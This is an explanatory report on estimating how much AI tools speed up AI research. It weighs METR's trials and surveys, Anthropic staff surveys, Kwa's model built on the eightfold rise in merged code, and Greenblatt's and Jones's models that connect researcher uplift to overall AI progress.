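METR is considering several new designs. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to follow their random assignments. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding tasks, but they would no longer be doing their own work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also reduce withholding, but even more AI enthusiasts would decline to take part, and the estimate would be less precise.

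### What staff report

Surveys have become the main direct evidence from inside AI companies because they do not require anyone to give up AI. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work and that it raised their productivity by 50%. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a 20% productivity gain. Most of the gain came from greater output, and the time spent on each kind of task fell only slightly. Some people spent much more time on tasks when using Claude, often because they had to clean up its code.

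Anthropic then ran two much smaller surveys about newer models. Fewer than 20 heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 gave speedup estimates with a median of 2 times and a mean above 3. Sixteen staff gave estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 that ranged from 1.3 to 8 times, with a median of 2.

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported it in April as a geometric mean. In June, Anthropic gave a median of about four and explained that respondents had estimated how much more output they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. Anthropic added that the true gain was probably "somewhat lower", because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

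METR ran its own survey of 349 technical workers from many employers between February and April 2026. About a third were academics or doctoral students, and the rest included software engineers, researchers, founders and managers. METR asked about value in three ways and separately about speed.

| Date | Respondents | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers | Productivity gain from Claude | 1.5 times (mean) |
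| Late 2025 | Fewer than 20 heavy users at Anthropic | Productivity gain with Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 times (median), above 3 (mean) |
| Early 2026 | 16 Anthropic staff | Productivity gain with Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 times (median), 2.5 (mean) |
| March 2026 | 130 Anthropic research staff | Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI | About 4 times (median) |
| February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Value of their work compared with no AI | 1.4 to 2 times (medians of three questions) |
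| February to April 2026 | The same 349 workers | Speed on their tasks compared with no AI | 3 times (median) |

### Why the answers probably run too high

The last two rows show how much the answers depend on the question. The same people's answers for speed were 1.5 to 2.1 times their answers for value. Even two questions about value that METR had designed to be equivalent produced noticeably different results. Respondents asked to estimate "productivity" or "output" without a definition have to choose between such meanings themselves, and METR suspects that many of Anthropic's staff counted the time saved on the tasks they do now.

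The answer would then include the full time saved on Cadillac tasks. In the August survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude. This extra work included dashboards, additional documentation and small repairs. If Claude assisted 59% of their work, the extra work made up about 16% of all their work. In the extreme case where the extra work was worth nothing but the 50% gain counted it in full, the gain on everything else would be about 26%.

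Sometimes the extra work is useful, but the hours saved are still a poor measure of its value. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one type of error by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Even if directing Claude took that engineer the whole month, the speedup would be 48-fold. But Anthropic had been putting off this cleanup and probably wouldn't have spent four years of an engineer's time on it. The March poll referred to projects that people would have worked on regardless, which excludes some of this extra work but may not exclude extra tasks within those projects.

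People who answer surveys also differ from those who don't. Anthropic got about half of its August responses from posts in internal chat channels and the rest by messaging 207 people directly, of whom 31% replied. The responses weren't anonymous, and respondents were judging their own employer's product. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in its survey, and participants who used AI more reported larger gains. Surveys are therefore likely to attract the kind of AI enthusiasts that METR's second trial lost. For the heaviest users of AI, the trial figure could be too low and the survey figure too high.

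Individuals also may not notice costs that fall on their colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records from the software company Faros AI covering 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. A developer who reports twice the output may be right, even if colleagues' extra review work offsets part of the time saved.

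Finally, people may misjudge their own speed, as in METR's first trial. Anthropic argued in its account of the August survey that this comparison might be unfair to its staff, because METR's developers had worked on familiar, complex code with many unwritten rules, and Anthropic's staff said they tend not to give Claude that sort of work. Choosing tasks well could produce a real gain. But METR's developers could also choose when to use AI, and in the recordings they used it on about five sixths of the issues where the rules allowed it. They lacked an accurate sense of when it helped, and a survey cannot show whether Anthropic's staff have one.

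METR's survey offers a few indirect checks on its respondents' estimates. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that they knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it, although they may have overcorrected or do work in which AI helps less. METR also examined seven respondents who put the gain at ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could inspect public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

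In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff made several claims that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic investigated and found that each contribution was real, but smaller than first thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's idea instead of discovering something itself. Anthropic checked only positive claims, so it would not have found contributions that people had underrated.

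### Whether the trend survives the bias

A common reply is that a constant bias doesn't distort the trend. If people always overstate their speedup by a factor of 1.5, a rise in their answers from 2 times to 4 times still means the true speedup doubled.

Anthropic's surveys are a poor basis for this argument. The reported gain rose from 1.5 times in August 2025 to 4 times in March 2026, but the surveys covered different groups. The August survey covered engineers and researchers from across the company, the next two covered small groups, and the March poll covered research teams. Anthropic also changed the question, and some published summaries give means while others give medians. Better models probably account for much of the increase, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the survey changes.

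METR's survey offers a cleaner comparison because each respondent answered the same value question for three dates. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. The March 2025 figure relies on memory, but it agrees with expectations at the time. Developers in METR's first trial expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, equivalent to a speedup of 1.32 times.

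The two trials allow a rough test of whether the bias stayed constant. In early 2025, people believed the speedup was about 1.3, roughly 1.5 times the measured 0.84. If the believed speedup then rose steadily to 2 by March 2026, it would have been about 1.7 in late 2025, which is about 1.4 and 1.6 times the second trial's estimates of 1.22 and 1.04. Both ratios are close to 1.5, as expected if the bias was constant. However, the surveys and trials covered different people, and the second trial's estimates are probably too low. If the true speedup in late 2025 was well above 1.22, the bias had already shrunk and the real trend was steeper than the trend in the surveys.

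The error can also grow as AI gets better at one part of a job, even when every respondent is perfectly accurate, because people then do more of that work and their speed rises by more than the value they create. METR's engineer, whose pull requests go twice as fast with AI, gets through the new mix of tasks 1.5 times as fast but creates only 1.41 times the value, so the speed figure is 6% too high. METR also calculates a case in which AI makes pull requests five times faster. The speed figure is then 3 and the value figure 2.24, a gap of 34%. With a tenfold speedup of half the work, as in the hypothetical team of ten, the figures are 5.5 and 3.2, and the gap exceeds 70%.

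So if people report larger speedups over time, that is good evidence that AI is helping more, but a weak guide to how much more. Questions about value avoid this particular problem. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would show whether the value they report in March 2027 matches their prediction of 2.5 times.

### Greenblatt's estimate and proposals for better surveys

In the April essay from Redwood Research, Greenblatt guessed that researcher uplift with Mythos Preview was about 1.55 times, far below the four times that staff reported. The guess for research engineering alone was about 1.75 times. Greenblatt also thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the matter in detail would give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. The essay does not derive these numbers from data.

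The known errors are large enough to explain the gap between the staff's figure of four and Greenblatt's guess. Dividing four by 1.5, the overestimate in METR's first trial, gives 2.7. If the staff were also reporting speed instead of value, and the two differed as much as they did in METR's survey, the result would fall to between about 1.2 and 1.8, a range that includes Greenblatt's guess. But the first correction is based on 16 programmers using much weaker models, and the second may be too large, because the March poll asked only about projects that people would have pursued anyway. A value above 2 is therefore still quite possible. Kwa's central estimate, based on the amount of code that Anthropic merged in the following quarter, is about 2.5.

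Greenblatt's main complaint was that outsiders had almost nothing else to go on. Mythos Preview was not publicly available, and the system card gave neither the exact question nor the time people had spent answering it. Greenblatt proposed that Anthropic publish both, and say so if the survey was low-effort. Greenblatt also thought the company should state its own best estimate of a precisely defined quantity, along with the estimates of senior people such as Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. Ideally, an outside organization would survey and interview staff in the same way at every AI company. It could also collect data on what people actually do with AI, and discount low-value work they would have skipped without it. Anthropic's June description of the question meets only a small part of this request.

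METR recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, survey enough people, and direct the question to managers or staff who study productivity, because they may judge the gains more soberly than the people doing the work. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary for a month to keep AI, but nobody had to pay. METR would like to run a stricter version in which some respondents actually lose access for a month. It also suggests asking employers what they would accept in return for losing AI, since employers receive most of the benefit.

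Choosing whom to survey is difficult. Greenblatt would rather survey employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and are interested in forecasting than a representative sample. Such people are less likely to confuse speed with value, but they have probably read the same trials and essays, so their answers might agree closely without being independent. METR's staff fit this description well, and METR is not certain whether their low estimates reflect better judgment or too much weight on an old result.

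## From faster coding to a more productive researcher

A survey respondent has to judge the gain to the whole job at once. Coding leaves records, so another approach is to measure the gain in coding and calculate what it does for the rest of the job. The simplest calculation uses Amdahl's law. If coding takes up a share β (beta) of a person's time and becomes g times faster, the same mix of work goes

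1 / ((1 − β) + β/g)

times faster. Suppose half of a 40-hour week is coding and coding becomes four times faster. The coding then takes 5 hours instead of 20 and the other work still takes 20, so the person finishes in 25 hours, a speedup of 1.6. As with the hypothetical team of ten, the speedup can never exceed 2.

Anthropic has already reached this limit. As its staff produced more code, human code review became a bottleneck. Staff also come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

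The gain from faster coding can be larger than Amdahl's law implies, because the law assumes that researchers keep the same proportions of coding and other work, and they can change the mix. For example, a researcher who used to spend a day working out which of three experiments was most promising might now code and run all three, replacing some of the thinking with extra code.

### When people can shift their time

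The simplest production function that allows for this is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = C^β × N^(1 − β)

Y is the value of a researcher's output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of time that went to coding before AI. C and N are measured relative to their levels before AI, so both start at 1. The best way to divide one's time does not depend on how fast coding is, as in the square-root formula for the team of ten, which is the case β = 0.5. So if coding becomes g times faster, C rises to g and N stays at 1, and researcher uplift is g^β. For a researcher who spent half their time coding before AI and now codes four times faster, uplift is the square root of 4, or 2. Amdahl's law would give this researcher an uplift of 2 only if coding took no time.

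The Cobb-Douglas function is a special case of the constant-elasticity function, usually called CES:

Y = [β C^ρ + (1 − β) N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Sigma (σ) is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. At σ = 0 they are strict complements, like left and right shoes: more of one is useless without more of the other. As σ approaches 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. Above 1, code and other work replace each other more easily. If people divide their time in the best way, researcher uplift U is

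U = [β g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

For coding that is four times faster and used to fill half the job, this gives:

| σ | Best share of time on coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements, Amdahl's law) | 20% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.8 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 50% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 80% | 2.5 |

Sigma matters even more when coding becomes extremely fast. If coding took no time, uplift would be 2 at σ = 0 and 4 at σ = 0.5, but unlimited at σ = 1 or above. Nobody has measured sigma between coding and the other parts of AI research, so an estimate that starts from the speed of coding has a wide range.

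### The eightfold rise in merged code

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR proposed avoiding this problem by using how much code people produce instead of how fast they produce it. The data come from Anthropic's June essay. The lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code itself, and climbed faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the number was eight times its 2021–2024 level, and Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code.

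The essay uses inconsistent baselines. Its introduction compares current output with 2021 to 2025, while a later passage compares it with 2024. Kwa uses 2021 to 2024. Output was flat until 2025, so the 2024 and 2021 to 2024 baselines are nearly the same, but including 2025 would raise the baseline somewhat. Anthropic also attributes the increase to "the typical engineer", but Kwa points out that the figure is total code divided by the number of contributors. A few very prolific people could therefore account for much of the increase.

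Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which removes one obvious reason to pad the code. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agreed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the eightfold figure alongside the staff surveys as a loose measure of how much AI adds to research effort.

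### How Kwa gets from 8 to 2.8

Kwa's argument appeared in METR's *Notes*, a series for unpolished research updates and speculation. Kwa presents the assumptions and the conclusion as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with.

The calculation assumes that the code is as good as before, that coding used to take up half the job, that AI brings no gain on other work, and that people divide their time in the way that produces the most value. Under these assumptions, with the Cobb-Douglas function, an eightfold rise in code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.83.

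For other values of sigma, the increase in code has to be separated from the increase in speed. Let M be the factor by which a person's code output has grown, here 8. M equals the coding uplift g multiplied by the change in time spent on coding. If people divide their time in the best way, the three quantities satisfy

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

Together with the formula for U, this determines both g and U for each sigma. Kwa's results for M = 8 are:

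| σ | Researcher uplift | Coding uplift | Share of time now spent on coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | | |
| 0.3 | 2.56 | about 114 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 23.3 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 2.80 | 12.5 | 32% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 8.0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2.86 | 5.7 | 70% |
| 2 | 2.91 | 4.8 | 83% |
| 3 | 3.07 | 4.2 | 95% |

Researcher uplift stays within 3% of 2.83 between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2, although people divide their working weeks very differently. At σ = 0.5, people need more of everything else to make use of their code, so they spend less time coding and do about 1.7 times as much other work. To still produce eight times the code, they have to code 23 times faster. At σ = 2, code can replace much of the other work, so they code for most of the week and do only about a third as much of everything else. They then have to code only 4.8 times faster to produce the same amount of code. The larger speedup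 at σ = 0.5 roughly makes up for the more limited use of extra code.

If Anthropic had instead reported that coding was eight times faster per hour, the result would have ranged from 2.2 at σ = 0.5 to 4.5 at σ = 2. Code output is more informative because it also reflects how people chose to spend their time, which depends on how useful they find more code.

The match is so close partly because of a coincidence. Near σ = 1, the effect of sigma on the logarithm of U is approximately

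β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The part in square brackets is zero when M = e², about 7.39. At M = 8 it is only 0.08, so with β = 0.5, raising sigma by one changes uplift by about 2%. At other values of M, the two effects cancel less exactly.

The eightfold figure also appears to rule out strict complements (σ = 0), where extra code is useful only if other work grows in proportion. Even if coding took no time, a researcher who used to spend half the week on other work could at most double that work, so at most twice as much code would be useful. Kwa goes further and argues that σ is at least 0.5, because coding is probably less than 23 times faster and Anthropic's staff probably spend more than 17% of their time on it. Anthropic could help test this by publishing how its staff now divide their time. A coding share close to the old one would suggest that σ is near 1.

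However, this argument works only if people write no more code than is worth their time. An eightfold rise could still occur with strict complements if three quarters of the code were useless.

### Low-stakes and high-stakes code

AI probably speeds up writing a plotting script more than writing the code for a large training run, where a hidden mistake can waste weeks, and such scripts may account for most of the new lines. Kwa therefore built a second model that separates low-stakes code from high-stakes code. Alpha (α) is the share of coding time that used to go to low-stakes code. The speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so if low-stakes coding becomes 27 times faster, high-stakes coding becomes 3 times faster. The two kinds of code are hard to substitute for each other (σ = 0.5), while code as a whole and other work still combine by the Cobb-Douglas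 function.

| α | Researcher uplift | Speedup on low-stakes code | Speedup on high-stakes code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.33 | 9.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 13.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.49 | 22.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.66 | 44.9 | 3.6 |

With α = 0.5, researchers shift their coding time toward high-stakes code, which has become the bottleneck. They end up with 11.8 times as much low-stakes code and 4.2 times as much high-stakes code. The average is 8, which matches Anthropic's figure. But because each kind is of limited use without the other, the value of the code is only 6.2 times as high, and the square root of 6.2 is 2.49.

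Kwa rejects values of α below 0.3 because they would require low-stakes coding to be more than 45 times faster. Kwa also finds values above 0.9 implausible, because they would mean that hardly any coding time used to go to work such as code review and large experiments. The remaining values of α give a range of 2.33 to 2.66. In the note's appendix, the formulas for time and value weight the two kinds of code differently unless α is 0.5. Consistent weights change the range to 2.40 to 2.76, so the discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion.

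### Whether a new line is worth an old one

Both models count every merged line at full value, so if AI uses more lines to do the same thing, M is too high. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who completed issues under both conditions added more lines when they could use AI, by a factor somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57. Kwa uses 1.83 as a central estimate but calls it sketchy. Dividing by 1.83 reduces the increase in code from 8 times to 4.4 times. With this plausible correction, the Cobb-Douglas estimate falls to 2.09, and the model with two kinds of code gives 1.84 to 2.08.

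Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the figure by much more than that, because most of the increase came after AI was already writing most of the code. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Kwa's impression is that the newer models are not much wordier than the ones they replaced, so most of the later growth should be real. But Kwa notes that researchers who no longer have time to read their code may let it bloat.

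Code can also be concise but barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web interface for following long agent runs and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. In the constant-elasticity function, extra code is already worth less, but its actual value may fall faster than in the function. If half of the merged code were worth a tenth as much as ordinary code, the eightfold rise would again shrink to 4.4-fold.

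Such code does have some value, since people choose to spend time on it. Kwa reasons that AI makes most people at METR less than 25 times faster on this kind of code, so an hour spent on it with AI yields what would have taken up to 25 hours by hand. Since they prefer that to an hour of writing core code themselves, the extra code must be worth at least 1/25 as much as core code for each hour it would have taken by hand.

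*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) shows that for "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only once AI makes them quick, the time apparently saved can exceed the value gained by any factor. One author began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app would once have taken months. Earlier tools had already shortened the work, but the author had still not started, so the apps cannot have been worth much. METR (2026) found a similar case among the survey respondents who reported the largest gains. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was in quantity, not value. The research organization Epoch AI treats its estimates of the effort behind AI-assisted code as an upper limit on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something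 different.

METR identifies a related error in an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that chatbot use of Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly use Claude for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for a task by 80%, which makes the task five times faster. In logarithmic form, the Cobb-Douglas calculation multiplies 0.11 by the natural logarithm of 5, which gives roughly 17%. But the fivefold speedup is for the particular requests people bring to Claude, such as translating one paragraph, and the calculation applies it to all work in the same category. An estimate for coding has the same weakness if AI greatly speeds up some coding and leaves the rest almost unchanged.

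People may also spend their time badly. Kwa mentions convenience, company policy and coding with AI often being more fun as possible reasons. This matters because the method infers the usefulness of code from people's choices. Suppose σ is 0.5 and coding is eight times faster, but researchers go on coding for half the week out of habit. They produce eight times the code and the same amount of other work, so the value of their output rises by a factor of only 1.8 under the constant-elasticity function. Kwa's method would infer an uplift of 2.75 from the eightfold increase in code. If the researchers had divided their time well, they would have written only 4.2 times as much code, but the value of their output would have risen by a factor of 2.2.

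Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on a single measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. Dividing 8 by 1.5 and then by 2 gives 2.7, which implies a Cobb-Douglas uplift of 1.6. The value of σ also matters more at this lower figure, with an uplift of 1.8 at σ = 0.5 and 1.5 at σ = 2.

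Another estimate also implies a large correction. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that in mid-2026 its member Daniel Kokotajlo put coding uplift at about 2. If that were true at Anthropic and coding used to take up half the job, even people who now only code could produce at most four times as much useful code as before, so the count of merged lines would overstate useful code at least twofold. The group also cites Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for all AI research labor.

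Kwa considers two further objections unlikely. The first is that AI speeds up a small part of coding enormously and the rest not at all. But Anthropic's staff now write very little code by hand, so they presumably gain something on most of it. The second is that the number of contributors has shrunk. Anthropic counts anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, so output per person would rise if people who rarely code stopped contributing altogether. Rush takes the question of who is counted more seriously. If the increase came mainly from people who don't do research, it would be weak evidence about research.

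Some errors could also make the estimate too low. If AI sped up all work other than coding by a factor of 1.3, the Cobb-Douglas result would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. The staff survey with a median of 4 suggests that AI helps with this other work, although respondents probably overestimated the gain. After weighing all of this, Kwa gives a central estimate of about 2.5.

### How much of the job was coding

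The assumption that coding filled half of the job comes from the people Kwa asked, who found about 50% reasonable. Kwa is quite unsure of it but keeps it fixed throughout the note. Changing it has a much larger effect than changing sigma. The table applies the Cobb-Douglas formula to the full eightfold increase, the increase after the 1.83 correction, and the increase implied by Rush's example.

| Share of time on coding before AI | 8 times the code | 4.4 times | 2.7 times |
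|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Taken at face value, the eightfold figure gives an uplift above 2 if coding filled more than a third of the job. That share has to be at least 47% after the 1.83 correction, and slightly more than 70% under Rush's assumptions.

The right coding share also depends on the job. A research engineer may have spent most of the week on code, while a research scientist who mainly chose and interpreted experiments may have spent far less. If the engineers produced most of the extra code, combining their output with an average coding share would misstate the gain for both groups. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish staff numbers broken down by seniority and by whether staff are researchers or engineers, which would let outsiders make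 the calculation for each group.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

Kwa divides the job into two parts. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a long list of tasks, some done by machines and some by people. Three things determine how much AI helps: the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at those tasks, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the whole. The rate of progress is proportional to

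[average of r(j)^θ over all tasks j]^(1/θ)

where r(j) is the output on task j and θ (theta) measures the strength of the bottlenecks. At θ = 1 this is an ordinary average, so excellent work on one task makes up for poor work on another. Jones assumes that θ is negative, in which case the weakest tasks count most and zero output on any task means no progress at all.

Theta plays the same role as ρ in the function Kwa uses. Jones prefers a θ of about −1, which gives the harmonic mean and corresponds to σ = 0.5. In an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated a negative θ in every field, with a median of about −1. However, that study compared teams with different people, not teams whose tools had improved. Jones also argues from experience that economics has not advanced at anything like the rate of computation, even though a computer can invert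 a matrix in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand.

With θ = −1, doing more kinds of tasks matters far more than doing a few of them extremely well. In Jones's example, machines account for a third of research spending and people account for the rest. If machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress would be only 2.25 times faster. If they also took over a quarter of the human tasks, it would be 4 times faster, and if they took over 90%, it would be 225 times faster. Even with infinitely productive machines, a tenfold acceleration requires taking over slightly more than half of the human tasks. These figures describe progress per dollar, with equipment and computing power among the inputs, so they are not estimates of researcher uplift.

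Strong bottlenecks only slightly lower Kwa's estimate of current uplift. At σ = 0.5, an eightfold rise in useful code still implies an uplift of 2.75, but it also implies that coding is 23 times faster and takes up only about 17% of researchers' time. If Anthropic's staff still code for about half the week, either the bottlenecks are weaker than Jones believes or people are writing more code than they can use, as in the case where the true gain was 1.8. Bottlenecks would limit future gains more, because if coding was half of the job and σ is 0.5, faster coding can never raise uplift above 4.

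Jones's model also shows why a task score is a poor summary of research ability. A benchmark percentage is an ordinary average, so success on easy tasks makes up for failure on hard ones, but in research one failed step can ruin the result. Jones suggests using benchmarks that divide a research project into its steps, such as PaperBench, which breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI in Jones's 2025 account could do 21% of them. If each task took a person equally long and AI did its 21% instantly and for free, the whole job would go 1.27 times faster by Amdahl's law. With σ = 0.5 and people free to shift their time, it would go 1.6 times faster. Jones proposes experiments to find out which figure is closer, by varying the effort on individual steps and measuring how the final result changes.

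All of these models assume that AI gives a lasting boost to human work. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, consider agents that find improvements on their own but can find only the easier ones, like a robot that picks apples up to a certain height. If λ (lambda) is the share of possible improvements within the agents' reach, the share still undiscovered is

λ e^(−h − a) + (1 − λ) e^(−h)

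where h and a stand for the search effort of humans and agents, each multiplied by how quickly they find things. More agent effort shrinks only the part on the left. If λ is one half, agents can at most halve what remains to be found, however long they run. After that, people remove the same percentage of the remainder per hour of effort as they did before. The agents have produced a single jump, and anyone who measured uplift during the jump would overestimate the lasting gain.

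The evidence that Cunningham and Shetty collected by April 2026 fits this pattern. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, a new training method called Muon, developed by humans, cut the time by 21%, while two improvements from AI systems saved about 1% each. In another project, an agent tried about 700 changes over two days and found about 20 that helped, which together produced a gain of about 11%. Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that an agent working independently on such problems contributed as much as an expert would in a week to a month, and that running it a second time would not double that contribution. However, better models get further before their gains level off, and each human discovery can create new easy improvements, so frequent model releases could make a series of jumps look like steady acceleration. The theoretical model also leaves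 out the help that AI gives people as they work, which is the only effect that Kwa's calculation includes.

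## From more productive researchers to faster AI progress

Doubling researchers' output does not double progress, because experiments still have to run on the same chips. If an experiment takes two days to plan and a week to run, a team that plans twice as fast finishes in eight days instead of nine.

Experiments use far more compute than final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite Josh You's estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs.

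### Greenblatt's formula

In an appendix to the April essay from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt combines labor and compute in a Cobb-Douglas function, the same form that Kwa uses for coding and other work:

research speedup = U^0.55 × C^0.45

U is researcher uplift and C is the factor by which compute for experiments has grown. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both U and C would double the speed of research. Setting C to 1 isolates the effect of the extra labor. Each doubling of uplift then speeds up research by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

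Only the two thirds of AI progress that Greenblatt attributes to algorithms speeds up, and not the third from larger training runs, which gives

AI progress speedup = 2/3 × research speedup + 1/3

With an uplift of 4, the figure that Anthropic's staff reported, the research speedup is about 2.15 and the AI progress speedup about 1.75.

The uplift needed for "twice as fast" depends on whether that means research or all AI progress. Doubling the speed of research takes an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. Doubling the speed of all AI progress requires research to go 2.5 times as fast, because 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2, and that takes an uplift of about 5.3. Both uplifts are higher than Kwa's 2.83.

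Greenblatt did not estimate the exponents from data, and considers a labor exponent as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the effect of changing the labor exponent, with the labor and compute exponents always summing to 1.

| Labor exponent | Research speedup at an uplift of 4 | AI progress speedup at an uplift of 4 | Uplift needed to double research | Uplift needed to double AI progress |
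|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.52 | 1.34 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 1.74 | 1.49 | 5.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.55 | 2.14 | 1.76 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.64 | 2.09 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

An uplift of 4 more than doubles the rate of AI progress if the labor exponent is 0.7, but raises it by only about a third if the exponent is 0.3. Better staff surveys would not settle which exponent is correct.

### How much progress comes from algorithms

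Growth rates offer a check on the two-thirds share. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability, so if it triples, a third of the compute is enough. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a tenfold gain in efficiency raises capability as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. On that assumption, if efficiency grows by a factor a each year and training compute by a factor t, the share of progress that comes from algorithms is

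ln a / (ln a + ln t)

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Estimates for efficiency vary more. In 2024, Ho and colleagues put the gain at threefold a year for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which compares the benchmark results of leading models with the compute used to train them, gives about sixfold. A 2026 estimate by Ho for the whole training process is tenfold. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year and Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, these rates imply:

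| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Share of progress from algorithms | Uplift needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 42% | 9.1 |
| 6 times | 54% | 6.7 |
| 10 times | 60% | 5.9 |

All three shares are below two thirds. With efficiency growing tenfold a year, its share would reach two thirds only if training compute grew no more than about 3.2-fold a year.

That may be closer to the truth at Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in December that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had typically guessed higher. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest models may have used more, since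 the statement covers only "most" of them.

Kaplan's statement supports a high share for algorithms, but we can't infer the labor exponent from it. Finding those algorithms may have required enormous experiments, and Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If algorithms account for 80% of progress, doubling the rate of AI progress requires an uplift of 4.4 with a labor exponent of 0.55, but 15 with an exponent of 0.3.

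Algorithms and compute are also hard to separate, because some algorithms help more in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. The design might save a tenth of the compute in a run of 10^20 operations but three quarters in a run of 10^25. If a company adopts it and then enlarges its runs, much of the eventual gain comes from the extra compute, and faster researchers could not have produced that part on their own. Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that pretraining efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale.

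### Other estimates of what a doubling takes

As Greenblatt understands it, doubling AI progress takes an uplift of about 8 in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Greenblatt's formula, a simplified version of that model with somewhat different constants, puts the required uplift at 5.3. A modest change to one constant would raise this to 8, either lowering the labor exponent from 0.55 to 0.44 or lowering the share of progress from algorithms from two thirds to 47%.

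Anthropic's figure is much higher. The April system card for Mythos Preview, which reported the fourfold productivity gain, stated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or about 40-fold. In Greenblatt's formula, a 40-fold uplift makes research 7.6 times as fast and AI progress 5.4 times as fast. These results are rough, because Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold, but they are far above a doubling. For a 40-fold uplift to only double progress, the labor exponent would have to be about 0.25.

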